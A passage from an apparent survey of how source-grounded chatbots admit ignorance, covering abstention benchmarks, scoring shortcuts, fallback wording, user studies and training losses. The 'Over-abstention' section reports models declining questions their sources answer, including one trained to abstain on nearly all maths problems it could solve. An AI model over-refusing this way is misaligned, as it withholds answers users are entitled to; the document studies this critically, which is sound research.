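These results suggest that stating thresholds in benchmarks would at first change how models rank more than how they behave, and that developers would have to train models to use the thresholds. The results do not refute the argument about incentives, since developers presumably built the models with the usual grading in mind. But it is unclear how much hallucination the incentive explains, because the argument shows which behaviour scores best under each rule without separating the effect of grading from other causes, such as fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts.

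### MTRAG-UN and the SemEval contest

Some tests of conversation already give credit for admitting ignorance. MTRAG, by Katsis and colleagues, contains 110 conversations with an average of 7.7 turns, and includes some questions that its documents do not answer. Its successor, MTRAG-UN, by Rosenthal and colleagues, has 666 tasks. Each task is a conversation up to a chosen question, and the model has to write the next reply. About 28% of the tasks are unanswerable or only partly answerable, compared with 15% in MTRAG.

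While writing the conversations, annotators had to include at least two unanswerable questions in each, meaning questions for which they could find no relevant passage. They also put underspecified questions, which are too vague to have a single clear meaning, at the end of new or existing conversations. The researchers then collected passages that fitted different interpretations of these questions, so that a model could respond to each.

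In a follow-up to the MTRAG benchmark, 13 models were told to say "I do not have specific information" if the documents lacked the answer, and to ask for clarification if the question was underspecified. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models admitted ignorance often enough to do fairly well on unanswerable questions, which no model had managed on the original MTRAG. Every model did badly on underspecified questions despite the instruction, usually because it picked one plausible meaning and answered that. All 13 models have downloadable weights, so the results do not cover the best closed models.

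The improvement on unanswerable questions may also be smaller than it looks. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, point out that in the SemEval-2026 contest based on MTRAG, the unanswerable questions in the task with reference passages came with no passages. A system could therefore succeed just by noticing that it had received none. The breakdown by question type in MTRAG-UN also comes from tests with reference passages, and its unanswerable questions by definition have none. The result probably shows that newer models admit ignorance when they receive no text. It is weaker evidence about the harder case, in which passages look relevant but lack the answer.

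The contest had separate tasks for finding passages, writing replies from reference passages, and doing both. Entrants did not receive labels showing which questions were answerable, according to the organisers' web page (IBM, *MTRAGEval*). In the winning system for the task with reference passages, seven models wrote candidate replies and GPT-4o-mini chose the best (Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues, 2026, *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8*). The system scored 0.783, compared with 0.639 for the strongest baseline. The winning score was 0.586 on the task where systems also had to find the passages. Failed searches probably explain part of the gap, and the loss of the empty-K shortcut may also contribute.

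The official scores adjust for whether a reply admits ignorance when it should. *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8* reports that this adjustment lowered its system's score from 0.562 to 0.487 when the system found its own passages. On unanswerable questions, the replies mostly stayed within the retrieved passages but did not always say that the answer was missing. A chatbot can therefore meet the attribution requirement but fail to admit ignorance, by offering supported facts that do not answer the question.

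### The effect of searching and of earlier turns

Giving a model a search tool can make it less likely to abstain from answering. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, and matched the two halves for topic and length. They tested nine models with and without a search tool. The table shows how often, on average, the models abstained when they should have.

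| Kind of unanswerable question | Example | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown to anyone | Who won the 2030 World Cup in football? | 65.0% | 60.4% |
| False premise | How many eggs do tigers lay? | 69.6% | 60.7% |
| Underspecified | What is the capital of Georgia? | 27.7% | 22.0% |

Georgia may mean the country or the American state. As in MTRAG-UN, models were worst at recognising this kind of problem.

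Search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, while correct abstention on the unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Most of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell by only about 2.5 points on average, from 52.7% to 50.2%.

The content of the retrieved documents mattered much more. The researchers had a language model sort the documents into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated the question had none. When a search for an unanswerable question returned only documents indicating that it had no answer, six models abstained 89% to 99% of the time. When it returned only documents that seemed to support an answer, they abstained 16% to 20% of the time. Documents indicating that a question had no answer made up only 13% to 22% of the search results, since people seldom record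 that something is unknown. Adding ten artificial documents of this kind for each question improved abstention by just 3.6 points, perhaps because the searches rarely ranked them highly.

Earlier turns in a conversation also affect whether a model abstains. Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini conversations of one to nine turns that all ended with the same questions. When the earlier questions were all answerable, the model became more likely to attempt an unanswerable one at the end, especially in longer conversations. When the earlier questions were all unanswerable, it abstained as often as before or slightly more. The model seems to continue the pattern of its earlier responses. This is a particular problem for help chatbots, because users may ask several routine questions before one that the help pages don't cover. The experiment used only one fairly old model, though, so the size of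 the effect in current systems is unknown.

### Reasoning models

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, found that fine-tuning models to reason at length before replying made them worse at noticing a missing answer. They tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included unknown answers, false premises, vague questions and outdated information. Abstention fell by 24% on average after this fine-tuning, and it fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects on which developers train such models most. Larger models did little better than smaller ones.

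Models may detect that a question is unanswerable and still answer it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain when they should. If so, the fault lies in the decision to answer, which should be easier to correct than an inability to detect missing information.

Later results are less discouraging. When Xie and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of o4-mini from low to high, correct abstention fell only from 46.6% to 45.4%, although the cost per correct response nearly tripled. The GPT-OSS models, which did comparatively well on MTRAG-UN's unanswerable questions, are also reasoning models. Reasoning models can evidently still abstain, and the loss that Kirichenko and colleagues measured may depend on how developers trained that generation of models.

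### When a missing reference document does not mean a missing answer

To score abstention, a tester has to know whether K contains the answer. This is simple when every system receives the same text, but systems that do their own searching each end up with a different K. Checking each one by hand would take too long, so as a shortcut the tester can use the reference documents, which the makers of the test have marked as relevant to each question. If the search returned none of them, the tester assumes that K lacks the answer and that the chatbot should abstain.

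Kochergin and Konovalov showed in October 2026 that this shortcut becomes less reliable as search improves. In their example, a user asks why glucose meters detect only glucose and not other sugars, such as sucrose. The search missed the reference document but returned another, which explains that the meters rely on glucose oxidase, an enzyme specific to D-glucose. This passage answers the question and appears word for word in the reference document. But because the test's makers had labelled the retrieved document irrelevant, the shortcut treats the answer as missing, and would mark the correct explanation as wrong and "I don't know" as right.

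To measure how often this happens, the researchers ran four search methods on 858 questions from RECOR, a set of conversations. They then used a language model, phi-4, to check whether the top five documents for each question contained the main points of the reference answer. The table covers the searches that returned no reference document. Search quality is a score from 0 to 1 for how highly a method ranks the reference documents.

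| Search method | Search quality | Searches where the answer was present anyway | Precision of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords from the latest message | .18 | 28% | .68 |
| Keywords from the whole conversation | .44 | 45% | .44 |
| Keywords from three expanded versions of the question | .55 | 68% | .18 |
| The same, plus a search by meaning | .59 | 72% | .10 |

Precision is the share of these searches for which the answer really was missing, leaving out cases where phi-4 found only part of it. With the weakest method, the answer was missing in 375 of 548 cases, a precision of .68. With the expanded questions, it was missing in 30 of 163, a precision of .18.

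Much of the decline arises because a good search rarely fails to find the answer. As search improves, a growing share of the searches that return no reference document have found the answer elsewhere. With the expanded questions, 41% of these answers were in documents that the test's makers had chosen as misleading near-matches for the same question. Others were in near-copies of a reference document, in the reference documents for another turn of the conversation or in a different part of the same web page.

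This can make a chatbot that abstains too often look much better than a useful one. A chatbot that always abstained would get full marks from the shortcut on the 163 searches in the second example, even though its documents contained the answer in 133 of them. Qwen3-4B, one of the models tested, answered about 65% of those 133 questions correctly, and the shortcut would count all of those answers as failures. The documents prompted the correct answers, since the model answered only 1% of the same questions correctly without them. That low score doesn't show that the model lacked the knowledge, because its instructions led it to abstain almost every time when it had no documents.

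The shortcut also distorts comparisons between methods for detecting a missing answer. When the researchers used the shortcut to label the questions, the best detector was the search engine's confidence score, which doesn't depend on reading the documents for an answer. When they used phi-4's labels instead, the best detector was Qwen3-4B's own judgement of whether it could answer. Switching labels changed the direction or statistical significance of 75 out of 258 comparisons that a study of this kind might report.

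Phi-4 may find an answer too easily in any document on the right topic, and its exact figures are uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 judged 250 cases without being shown which search method had produced them. It put the precision at .70 for the weakest method and .21 for the strongest, a steep decline but a smaller one than phi-4 found. Five other models also found a decline. All of these judges saw the reference answer, which could have made them lenient in the same way. However, when phi-4 was given documents retrieved for a different conversation, it found an answer in only 4.1% of cases.

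The problem also appeared in MTRAG, where people had chosen the relevant passages while talking to a live system. Precision fell from .72 with the weakest search method to .50 with the strongest. Many of the answers were in passages the annotators never saw. Kochergin and Konovalov also mention a question in the SemEval contest that annotators had labelled unanswerable, although 27 systems found relevant passages for it. Meng and Ilvovsky's figure for failed searches relies on the same kind of label, so some of those searches may have found an answer.

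Kochergin and Konovalov recommend judging each system's K by its content, as Joren and colleagues do, using judges from more than one model family and testing those judges on documents that cannot contain the answer. This takes more work than checking for reference documents, but without it, a comparison of two chatbots with different search engines can rank the worse one higher.

### Over-abstention

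Over-abstention means declining a question that the source does answer. A test that contains only unanswerable questions can't detect it, because a chatbot that always declined would get a perfect score. In the study by Xie and colleagues, Hermes3-3B without search had the highest rate of correct abstention of the nine models but also the lowest accuracy on answerable questions, at 35.0%. Researchers therefore need to report both how often a chatbot declines when the source has the answer and how often it answers when the source doesn't.

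Under the threshold rule, too much caution can lose as many points as too little. With t = 0.75, answering with a 0.6 chance of being right loses 0.6 points on average, while declining with a 0.95 chance of being right gives up an average of 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.8 points.

Attempts to encourage abstention often make models less accurate on answerable questions. When Xie and colleagues added examples of good abstention to the instructions of six models that could search, correct abstention rose from 50.2% to 63.4% on average, but accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4% to 69.6%. For GPT-4o-mini, correct abstention rose by 19.5 points and accuracy fell by 4.2. Most developers would accept that trade-off, but it looks less attractive for a chatbot whose users rarely ask unanswerable questions. If only one question in ten is unanswerable, GPT-4o-mini would gain about 2 correct abstentions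 per 100 questions and lose nearly 4 correct answers.

Training can make a model abstain far more often. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports an experiment in which a large penalty for errors led a small model to abstain on at least 99% of school mathematics problems, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

Over-abstention is hardest to judge when K contains part of the answer. If a user asks when the Alder Bridge opened and who designed it, and K gives only the date, the best reply gives the date and says that the designer is missing. A scorer that looks for admissions of ignorance may count this reply as a refusal to answer. Kochergin and Konovalov note that one team in the SemEval contest complained similarly that the scoring penalised cautious answers even when the passages supported them.

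## Admitting ignorance and moving the conversation forward

A fallback response is the whole reply that a chatbot gives when it recognises that K does not contain the answer, including the admission of ignorance and whatever follows it. Saying "I don't know" is not enough, because FaithDial's rule also requires the chatbot to continue the conversation using K.

Dziri and colleagues had a linguist examine 45 of the finished dialogues, which contained 400 replies, to see how often their editors had needed fallbacks. In 48% of the dialogues, the seeker said something that the bot could not answer from K, and in those dialogues an average of 33% of the bot's replies were fallbacks. If the dialogues were of similar length, about one reply in six was a fallback overall. Factual questions about the topic prompted half of the fallbacks, personal questions 30% and requests for opinions 20%.

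So a better source would not have prevented half of the fallbacks. A longer article about surfing, for example, would not reveal whether the chatbot surfs. These shares come from only about 60 fallbacks in an unusual setting. The apprentices in Wizard of Wikipedia were chatting with other people, so they asked about hobbies and opinions, which users of a bank's help chatbot would probably do less. K was also a single sentence, which leaves more factual questions unanswered than a full set of help pages would.

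### The parts of a fallback response

A full fallback contains an admission of ignorance, its scope, a reason and a next step, although a short reply may combine or omit some of these.

The scope is how far the ignorance extends. "My sources don't give the cost of the Alder Bridge" is a claim about K, whereas "Nobody knows what the Alder Bridge cost" is a claim about the world and needs its own source, such as a page reporting that the accounts were lost. A chatbot that finds no cost in five passages and replies that no record survives has hallucinated. Even "our website doesn't give the cost" may be too strong, because the search may have missed the right page. Often a chatbot can safely say only that it couldn't find the cost in the pages it searched.

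The reason a chatbot cannot answer affects what the user should do next. If K covers only part of the subject, another page or a person may have the rest. If the question assumes something false, the user needs a correction. If the user has asked about the chatbot's private life, it cannot answer because it is a bot, and no further search will help.

After admitting ignorance, the chatbot may offer a related fact, ask the user a question, refer them to someone who can help or change the topic. Any factual claim it makes in doing so still needs support from K.

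### Cooperative answers from databases

Researchers were already working on this problem in the late 1970s and 1980s. They built programs that turned English questions into database queries, and found that a correct answer could mislead. Suppose a university's database lists no French students, and someone asks which French students failed a course. The query returns nothing, so the program replies "none". The user will probably conclude that there were French students and they all passed.

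*Cooperative Responses from a Portable Natural Language Query System* (Kaplan, 1982) describes CO-OP, a program designed to prevent such misunderstandings. Kaplan called a proposition a presumption of a question if all but one of the question's direct answers entail it. Here, every direct answer except "none" names a French student and so entails that there are French students. If the presumption is false, "none" is the only direct answer left, and giving it leaves the user's mistake uncorrected. CO-OP would instead deny the presumption with a reply such as "I don't know of any French students", which Kaplan called a corrective indirect response. This wording is sensibly limited to what the database contains, since French students might exist without being in it.

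According to *The Architecture of a Cooperative Respondent*, transcripts of natural dialogue show that people typically do several things in one cooperative reply, such as answering the question, pointing out a misconception, and describing and justifying another course of action.

If an expert answers a question without mentioning a complication, the listener assumes there isn't one. This is an example of Grice's implicature. A chatbot can mislead its user in the same way if it offers a related fact in place of an answer.

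A program that answers from a database can check whether there are any French students by running a smaller query, and the result is definite within that database. A chatbot that answers from text has no equivalent check, because a fact missing from five passages may still be true.

### Wording the admission

The simplest way for a chatbot to improve on "I don't know" is to say what it doesn't know. Shrivastava, Dhole and colleagues (2020), in *Saying No is An Art*, give the example of a flight-booking chatbot whose user asks to talk to India's prime minister. The chatbot could ignore the request and ask where the user wants to fly, or it could begin its reply with "I'm not sure about that". They prefer that it say it isn't sure how the user can talk to Prime Minister Narendra Modi, and then offer to book a flight.

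Restating the question shows the user how the chatbot understood it. If someone asks about Sunday hours and the chatbot replies that it doesn't know the Saturday hours, the user can see the mistake, which a stock phrase would have hidden.

The researchers generated such replies in two ways. One program used nine grammatical templates to turn a question into a statement, swap "you" and "I" where necessary, and add an opening such as "I don't know if". It could handle only about 55% of a large set of questions from Quora. They then trained T5 on 100,000 pairs, each containing one of the program's replies and a paraphrase of the original question. T5 could respond to anything, and raters found 87.2% of its replies grammatical, compared with 81.6% for the templates. But they rated its replies less relevant, at 3.66 out of 5 compared with 3.97.

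Some of T5's admissions of ignorance introduced unsupported material. When asked about the effect of India's withdrawal of its 500 and 1,000 rupee notes, it replied that it wasn't sure what its views on Modi's decision were. The question mentioned neither Modi nor anyone's views. The templates avoid this because they reuse the user's own words. Shrivastava and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which stock replies made users less engaged, but they did not test whether users preferred replies that reuse their own words.

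A chatbot can also explain why it has no answer. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Just Say "I don't know"!*, use the example of asking which animal is on top of the men's Wimbledon trophy. The trophy is topped by a fruit-like design, not an animal, so the helpful reply corrects the assumption, much as CO-OP did. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models to explain what was wrong with questions that were incomplete, ambiguous, about the future or based on a false assumption.

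GPT-4 compared the replies of one of these models, Vicuna, before and after the training. It rated the trained version better about 59% of the time on one set of questions and 60% on another, a modest improvement. The improvement was larger when people scored the replies.

| Vicuna's replies, average human score | Honesty | Comprehensibility | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without training | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
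| With a prompt hinting that the question may have no answer | 1.13 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| With training to explain | 1.38 | 1.05 | 1.24 |

A hint in the prompt produced most of the gain in comprehensibility, but little of the gain in helpfulness. The trained model's helpfulness also varied widely by type of question. It scored 1.95 on questions about the future, where it is easy to explain that something hasn't happened yet, but only 0.40 on ambiguous ones.

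These questions have no definite answer anywhere, whereas a chatbot that answers from sources mostly faces questions that someone else could answer. The models also drew their explanations from their training. A chatbot that follows FaithDial's rules could say that the Wimbledon trophy has a fruit on top only if K included that fact. Otherwise, it could say only that K doesn't mention an animal.

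### Choosing the next step

*NewsDialogues* offers the clearest ranking of what to do after the admission. For this collection, Li, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *NEWSDIALOGUES*, had pairs of people hold 1,000 conversations in Chinese about news articles. One person, the agent, could read the article and the other could not. About a quarter of the users' questions (1,057 of 4,398) had no direct answer in the article. The agents were to try three strategies in order:

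1. Give related information from the article. They did this for 46.3% of the unanswerable questions.
2. If there was none, lead the conversation to a related key topic of the article (42.6%).
3. If neither suited the conversation, make small talk (11.2%).

The order makes sense because related information may meet part of the user's need, a new topic at least tells the user something, and small talk only keeps the conversation going. In an example of the first strategy, a user asks whether an old man is awake yet, and the agent replies that he is still in intensive care and his condition is unclear. This doesn't answer the question, but it is close to what the user wants to know.

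The other two strategies made it easy to speculate. When a user asked why a man had driven after an overdose, the agent said that the article didn't mention it and moved on to the dangers of doing so, but added that he probably didn't understand the harm. When another user asked whether a girl had said why she went somewhere, the agent said it didn't know, but suggested that she might be naughty. Both guesses were unsupported, and the one about the girl was also unkind.

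Changing the topic gracefully is also hard. Li and colleagues had people rate conversations with two trained models and with human agents on six qualities, each from 1 to 3. The human agents scored lowest on how naturally they changed the topic, at 2.60, and the models scored 2.09 and 2.16 on the same quality. These ratings cover every change of topic, not only those that followed an unanswerable question, so they don't show which of the three strategies works best. The ranking also suits people who want to chat about the news. Someone asking a bank about a fee is unlikely to welcome a new topic.

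If a question is too vague to answer, it is often best for the chatbot to ask what the user meant. For MTRAG-UN, Rosenthal and colleagues wrote model replies that followed one of three patterns, depending on how many meanings the passages suggested.

| Plausible meanings | Pattern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Two or three | Describe or answer each, then ask | Name two astronauts, say what each is known for and ask which one the user means |
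| Four to eight | List them without details, then ask | Name four fast food chains and ask which one the user means |
| Many or unlimited | Ask directly | Ask which segment of smart design the user is talking about |

The first pattern may save the user a turn, since the reply already contains the answer for each meaning. Such a reply would become unreadable with eight meanings, so the second pattern leaves out the details. Unlike an open question, a list may also lead the user to assume that it includes every possibility in K.

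**Referring the user elsewhere.** Customer service staff often give a phone number or a web page when they can't answer, but none of these studies tested that strategy. Even research on customer service can leave out questions the agent can't answer. *Beyond Domain APIs* (Kim, Eric and colleagues, 2020) added 9,072 questions and replies to conversations about booking hotels, trains and restaurants, using answers from pages of frequently asked questions. When a user asks whether a restaurant accepts American Express, the agent replies that the restaurant takes only cash and asks whether that would work. The reply is considerate, but the agent has the answer. The researchers assumed that either the booking system or the pages could handle every message, so these conversations wouldn't train a chatbot to refer users elsewhere.

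Even a referral can contain a hallucination, so the phone number and any claim about what the person who answers can do must come from K.

### A question about Sunday opening hours

Suppose a chatbot answers questions for a bicycle shop. Its source is a short web page that gives the shop's "weekday hours" (9 am to 5 pm), its phone number (555 0142) and the year it started repairing bicycles (1987). A user asks when the shop opens on Sunday. The table compares five possible replies.

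| Reply | Does the page support its claims? | Does it admit the gap? | Does it help the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop is open from 10 am to 4 pm on Sunday. | No | No | No |
| I don't know. | It makes no claim about the shop | Yes | No |
| I don't know, but the shop has repaired bicycles since 1987. | Yes | Yes | No |
| The shop is open from 9 am to 5 pm on weekdays. | Yes | No | It may mislead |
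| I can only find weekday hours, which are 9 am to 5 pm, so I can't tell whether the shop opens on Sunday. You could call 555 0142 to check. | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The invented hours are the worst reply, because the user may cycle to a closed shop.

When a user asks about Sunday hours, a bare "I don't know" is honest, but it leaves out a phone number the chatbot has. The user also can't tell whether the page lacks those hours or the chatbot didn't understand the question.

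The reply about 1987 follows FaithDial's rule as written, since it admits ignorance and continues with a fact from K. It might be a good reply in a conversation about the history of cycling shops. FaithDial's seekers wanted to learn about a topic, so almost any fact about it could move the conversation forward. This user wants to plan a trip, and the fact about 1987 doesn't help with that.

The reply that gives only the weekday hours is harder to judge. Everything in it is true according to the page, but a user who asked about Sunday will naturally conclude that the shop is closed, which the page doesn't state. If the page had listed the same times under "opening hours: Monday to Friday", many readers would accept that, according to the page, the shop is closed on Sunday. The heading "weekday hours" leaves it unclear whether the shop opens at the weekend.

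The last reply contains the same related fact, but the admission stops the user from drawing the wrong conclusion. "I can only find" limits the claim to what the chatbot has seen, the mention of weekday hours explains the gap, and the phone number gives the user a way to fill it. The reply is less useful to someone who asks on a Sunday morning, when there may be nobody in the shop to answer the phone.

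### Why a fixed phrase tests only half the rule

Benchmarks often check for an admission of ignorance because it is easy to score. MTRAG-UN, for example, instructs the model to say "I do not have specific information" but doesn't require it to offer a next step. A model judge then checks whether the reply amounts to "I don't know".

In the bicycle shop example, such a judge should accept the bare "I don't know", the reply about 1987 and the full fallback. A separate judge of attribution should reject only the invented hours. Even together, the two judges can't distinguish the full fallback from a bare admission, or from an admission followed by an irrelevant fact. A model that follows the instruction literally will produce the bare admission, and a developer who chose models by this score would have little reason to improve on that reply.

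Rosenthal and colleagues are stricter about vague questions, for which their judge accepts a reply only if it asks the user for the missing information. The judge's instructions give "I can't answer because I don't have your location" as an example of a failing reply, because it mentions what is missing without asking for it. The judge correctly assessed 96.2% of a sample of 80 replies, so scoring this kind of next step automatically seems feasible. But this requirement applies only to vague questions, and a chatbot that answered an unanswerable question with "I do not have specific information" would still pass.

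FaithDial's own test comes closer to testing the full rule. Dziri and colleagues had three people judge whether models' replies to 200 unanswerable questions were appropriate, and the three agreed closely, with an alpha of 0.9. Human judges can consider the whole reply, including whether the next step suits the question. But developers can't tell from a single verdict on appropriateness which part of a bad reply went wrong, so they would learn more from separate scores for the admission, its scope and the next step.

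### How users respond to admissions of uncertainty

In most experiments with users, the system has expressed doubt but still given an answer, which is milder than a fallback. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most also saw answers from a fictional search engine, half of which were wrong. For some participants, half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", while for others the doubt was impersonal, as in "It's not clear, but it seems". Everyone could follow links or search the internet.

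| What participants saw | Agreed with the system | Final answer correct | Wish to use the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with no expression of doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| First-person doubt on half of the answers | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal doubt on half of the answers | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No answers from a system | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

When the system expressed doubt in the first person, this made people rely on it less and answer more questions correctly. The differences from the group that saw no expressions of doubt were statistically significant on all three measures. Impersonal expressions of doubt had weaker effects on reliance and accuracy, and neither effect was significant.

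Expressing doubt worked partly by leading people to check other sources. Participants who saw first-person doubt said they had based their response on their own internet search for 34.1% of the system's doubtful answers and 23.0% of its other answers. A further analysis suggested that accuracy rose because people accepted fewer of the system's wrong answers, although they still accepted many.

These gains came even though the researchers assigned the expressions of doubt at random, so the system was as likely to express doubt about a right answer as about a wrong one. The doubt probably helped because the system was so unreliable. People with no system did best, so anything that encouraged users to look elsewhere was likely to improve their results. If a system were right 95% of the time, random doubt would mostly waste its users' time. A chatbot that admits ignorance only when K lacks the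 answer should do better than one that expresses doubt at random, but the experiment can't show by how much.

In the experiment, people who saw first-person doubt were also less willing to use the system, and one complained that it was "very non-committal". Their ratings of its trustworthiness barely changed, from 3.90 to 3.86 out of 5. A company that wants people to return to its chatbot therefore has a reason to avoid "I'm not sure", even though users make better decisions when they see it. Impersonal wording did not reduce people's willingness to use the system. "The page gives only weekday hours" is also impersonal and more informative than "It's not clear", but the experiment did not include a statement of that kind.

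The exact wording can matter a great deal. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 88% of the time when it was introduced by "I'm sure it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's", 16% after a phrase that mentioned some uncertainty and offered a guess, and 4% after "I'm not sure, maybe it's". In the medical experiment, by contrast, people agreed with 73.4% of the answers that expressed first-person doubt. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because the tasks were different and agreeing with an answer after checking it is not the same as relying on it. Both experiments suggest that people notice an admission at the start of a reply. If a chatbot opens with "I'm not sure" and then states a fact that K fully supports, users may doubt that fact too, so it is safer to attach the admission to the information that is missing.

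### What clarifying questions do to users

Asking users a question can make them less careful with the next reply. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or buying a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before making a recommendation. Each person received three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement. For example, one task required the lock to be in place within a week, but the recommended lock would take two weeks to arrive.

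People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. They also spent less time reading the recommendation (55.0 seconds on average, compared with 80.7) and accepted more recommendations without changes.

| Recommendations accepted unchanged | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty | 39% | 52% |

The questions made people more likely to accept correct recommendations, which is a benefit, but acceptance of faulty ones rose by almost as much. People's general trust in the assistant did not change, so a survey about trust would have missed the effect.

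People accepted the recommendation more often when the mistake was in a part the assistant had asked about (60%) than when it was in the part the assistant had not asked about (43%). They were also less likely to point out a mistake in a part they had discussed (23% compared with 37%). One plausible explanation is that they saw the assistant respect the preference they had just given and assumed it had also got the rest of that part right.

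The experiment can't separate the effect of being asked a clarifying question from the effect of getting a more personal recommendation, because the assistant used people's answers to make its recommendation. Zheng and colleagues deliberately combined the two because people encounter them together in practice. The mistakes in the experiment also concerned the user's requirements rather than facts from a source. In a pilot study with 21 people, six noticed a broken requirement but only one noticed a statement that contradicted the source. Unsupported claims may therefore be even easier to miss, whether or not the chatbot has asked a question first.

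## Training models to follow the three rules

A developer can state the three rules in a prompt or train a model to follow them. Training needs a signal that marks some replies as better than others. Early work used human replies for the model to imitate, while later methods use comparisons between replies or a numerical reward. The model learns whatever improves the signal, so a signal that covers only one rule can make the model worse at the others.

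### Cleaner conversations to imitate

FaithDial's edited conversations contain examples of all three rules, so a model that imitates them can learn the rules together. The training works in the same way as on Wizard of Wikipedia. For a human reply with words y₁ to yₙ, it minimises

L = −(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, H, K).

The loss, L, is small when the model gives a high probability to each word of the human reply, whether or not K supports it.

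Training T5 on FaithDial's cleaned replies instead of Wizard of Wikipedia cut its hallucination rate by more than half, according to human raters, even though FaithDial is only about a third of the size.

Filtering the old conversations takes less work than editing them. Rashkin and colleagues kept only the wizard replies that avoided the first person, took most of their words from K and passed an entailment classifier. This left about 12,000 of the 73,571 training replies. On familiar topics, the classifier accepted 91.9% of the replies from a T5 trained on this subset, compared with 45.1% for a T5 trained on everything. That comparison is partly circular, because they had also used the classifier to choose the training examples. Filtering also helps only with the attribution rule. It can't add a good fallback where the wizard invented an answer, and it removes any reply containing "I don't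 know" because of the "I".

### FaithDial's contrastive loss

Imitation shows a model what to write but not what to avoid. Since FaithDial has a hallucinated and a faithful version of many turns, Dziri and colleagues could add a second loss that uses the hallucinated replies as counterexamples:

L = −log [exp(c · x⁺) / Σ exp(c · x′)].

Here c is a list of numbers representing H and K together, and x⁺ is another list representing the faithful reply. The product c · x⁺ is larger when the two lists match better. The sum runs over the faithful reply and up to eight hallucinated ones. The loss therefore falls when the faithful reply matches its context better than the hallucinated replies do.

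Suppose that the faithful reply scores 2 and two hallucinated replies score 1 and 0. The fraction is e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰), or about 0.67, and the loss is 0.41. If training lowers the score of the higher-scoring hallucination from 1 to 0, the fraction rises to 0.79 and the loss falls to 0.24.

The counterexamples need to be hard to tell from good replies, or the model will learn little from them. The researchers made most of theirs by altering the source. If K stated that the Alder Bridge opened in 1931 and replaced a ferry, a program might change "opened" to "closed" or name something other than a ferry. A model trained on Wizard of Wikipedia would then write a reply from the real conversation and the altered K. The reply would be fluent and on topic, but the real K wouldn't support it. The researchers also used original wizard replies that annotators had marked as hallucinated.

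With this loss, the share of replies in which raters found hallucination fell from 23.2% to 19.9%, a small gain compared with the effect of cleaning the data. Average scores on four-point scales also rose, from 3.63 to 3.79 for cooperativeness, from 2.33 to 2.60 for engaging the user, and from 2.43 to 2.92 for using K in a new way instead of copying it.

The same model gave appropriate replies to 83.2% of FaithDial's unanswerable questions, compared with 33.3% for a model trained on Wizard of Wikipedia. Most of this difference probably comes from the data, because the original wizards seldom had to admit not knowing something. But the weaker model was also trained with loss truncation, which skips examples that the model predicts very poorly, on the theory that many of them are faulty. Dziri and colleagues did not report how a plain T5 trained on FaithDial handled these questions.

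### A judge trained on the same conversations

FaithDial's own classifier flagged hallucination in only 4.3% of the replies from a plain T5 trained on FaithDial, whereas human raters found it in 23.2%. The classifier's rates were much closer to the raters' for models trained on Wizard of Wikipedia.

| Training data and method (all T5) | Hallucination, classifier | Hallucination, human raters |
|---|---|---|
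| Wizard of Wikipedia, plain | 46.5% | 55.8% |
| Wizard of Wikipedia, control tokens | 45.2% | 44.2% |
| Wizard of Wikipedia, loss truncation | 41.4% | 42.5% |
| FaithDial, plain | 4.3% | 23.2% |
| FaithDial, control tokens | 5.7% | 20.8% |
| FaithDial, loss truncation | 4.0% | 24.2% |
| FaithDial, contrastive loss | 1.4% | 19.9% |

The raters saw only 200 replies from each model, but the gaps are too large to be due to chance. They fit the earlier explanation that the classifier partly detects the editors' style, which a model trained on FaithDial keeps even when it gets a fact wrong.

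A developer who trusted this classifier would conclude that cleaner data had removed 91% of the hallucination, but the raters' figures give 58%. Using an unrelated judge is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee a better estimate. Q² is an older measure that turns a reply into questions and checks whether K gives the same answers. T5's Q² score rose only from 75.2 to 79.5 when it was trained on FaithDial instead of Wizard of Wikipedia, which understates the improvement the human raters found. The researchers suspect that Q² overlooks partial hallucinations.

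### Control tokens

Control tokens, called "control codes" in earlier sections, let a developer train on mixed conversations without discarding any. Before training, a program labels each human reply by whether it uses the first person, whether the share of its words found in K is high, medium or low, and whether an entailment model classifies it as entailed. These labels go at the start of the model's input, so the model learns which kinds of reply go with which labels. When the model is in use, the developer always supplies the labels for a reply that is impersonal, closely matches K and is entailed.

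Rashkin and colleagues tested the labels separately and together on T5. With no labels, the classifier accepted 44.4% of the replies. The label for impersonal replies alone raised this to 65.1%, another sign that much of the effect comes from removing personal remarks. All three labels together raised it to 89.4%. They also increased the share of words taken from K, from 63.9% to 84.2%, so the model was copying more.

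The labels don't help a model draw a conclusion that isn't stated in K. In one test conversation, the user asks whether the boxer George Foreman invented the grill named after him. According to K, Michael Boehm created the concept. GPT2 with control tokens answered "yes, he did it by michael boehm", and plain GPT2 also got this wrong.

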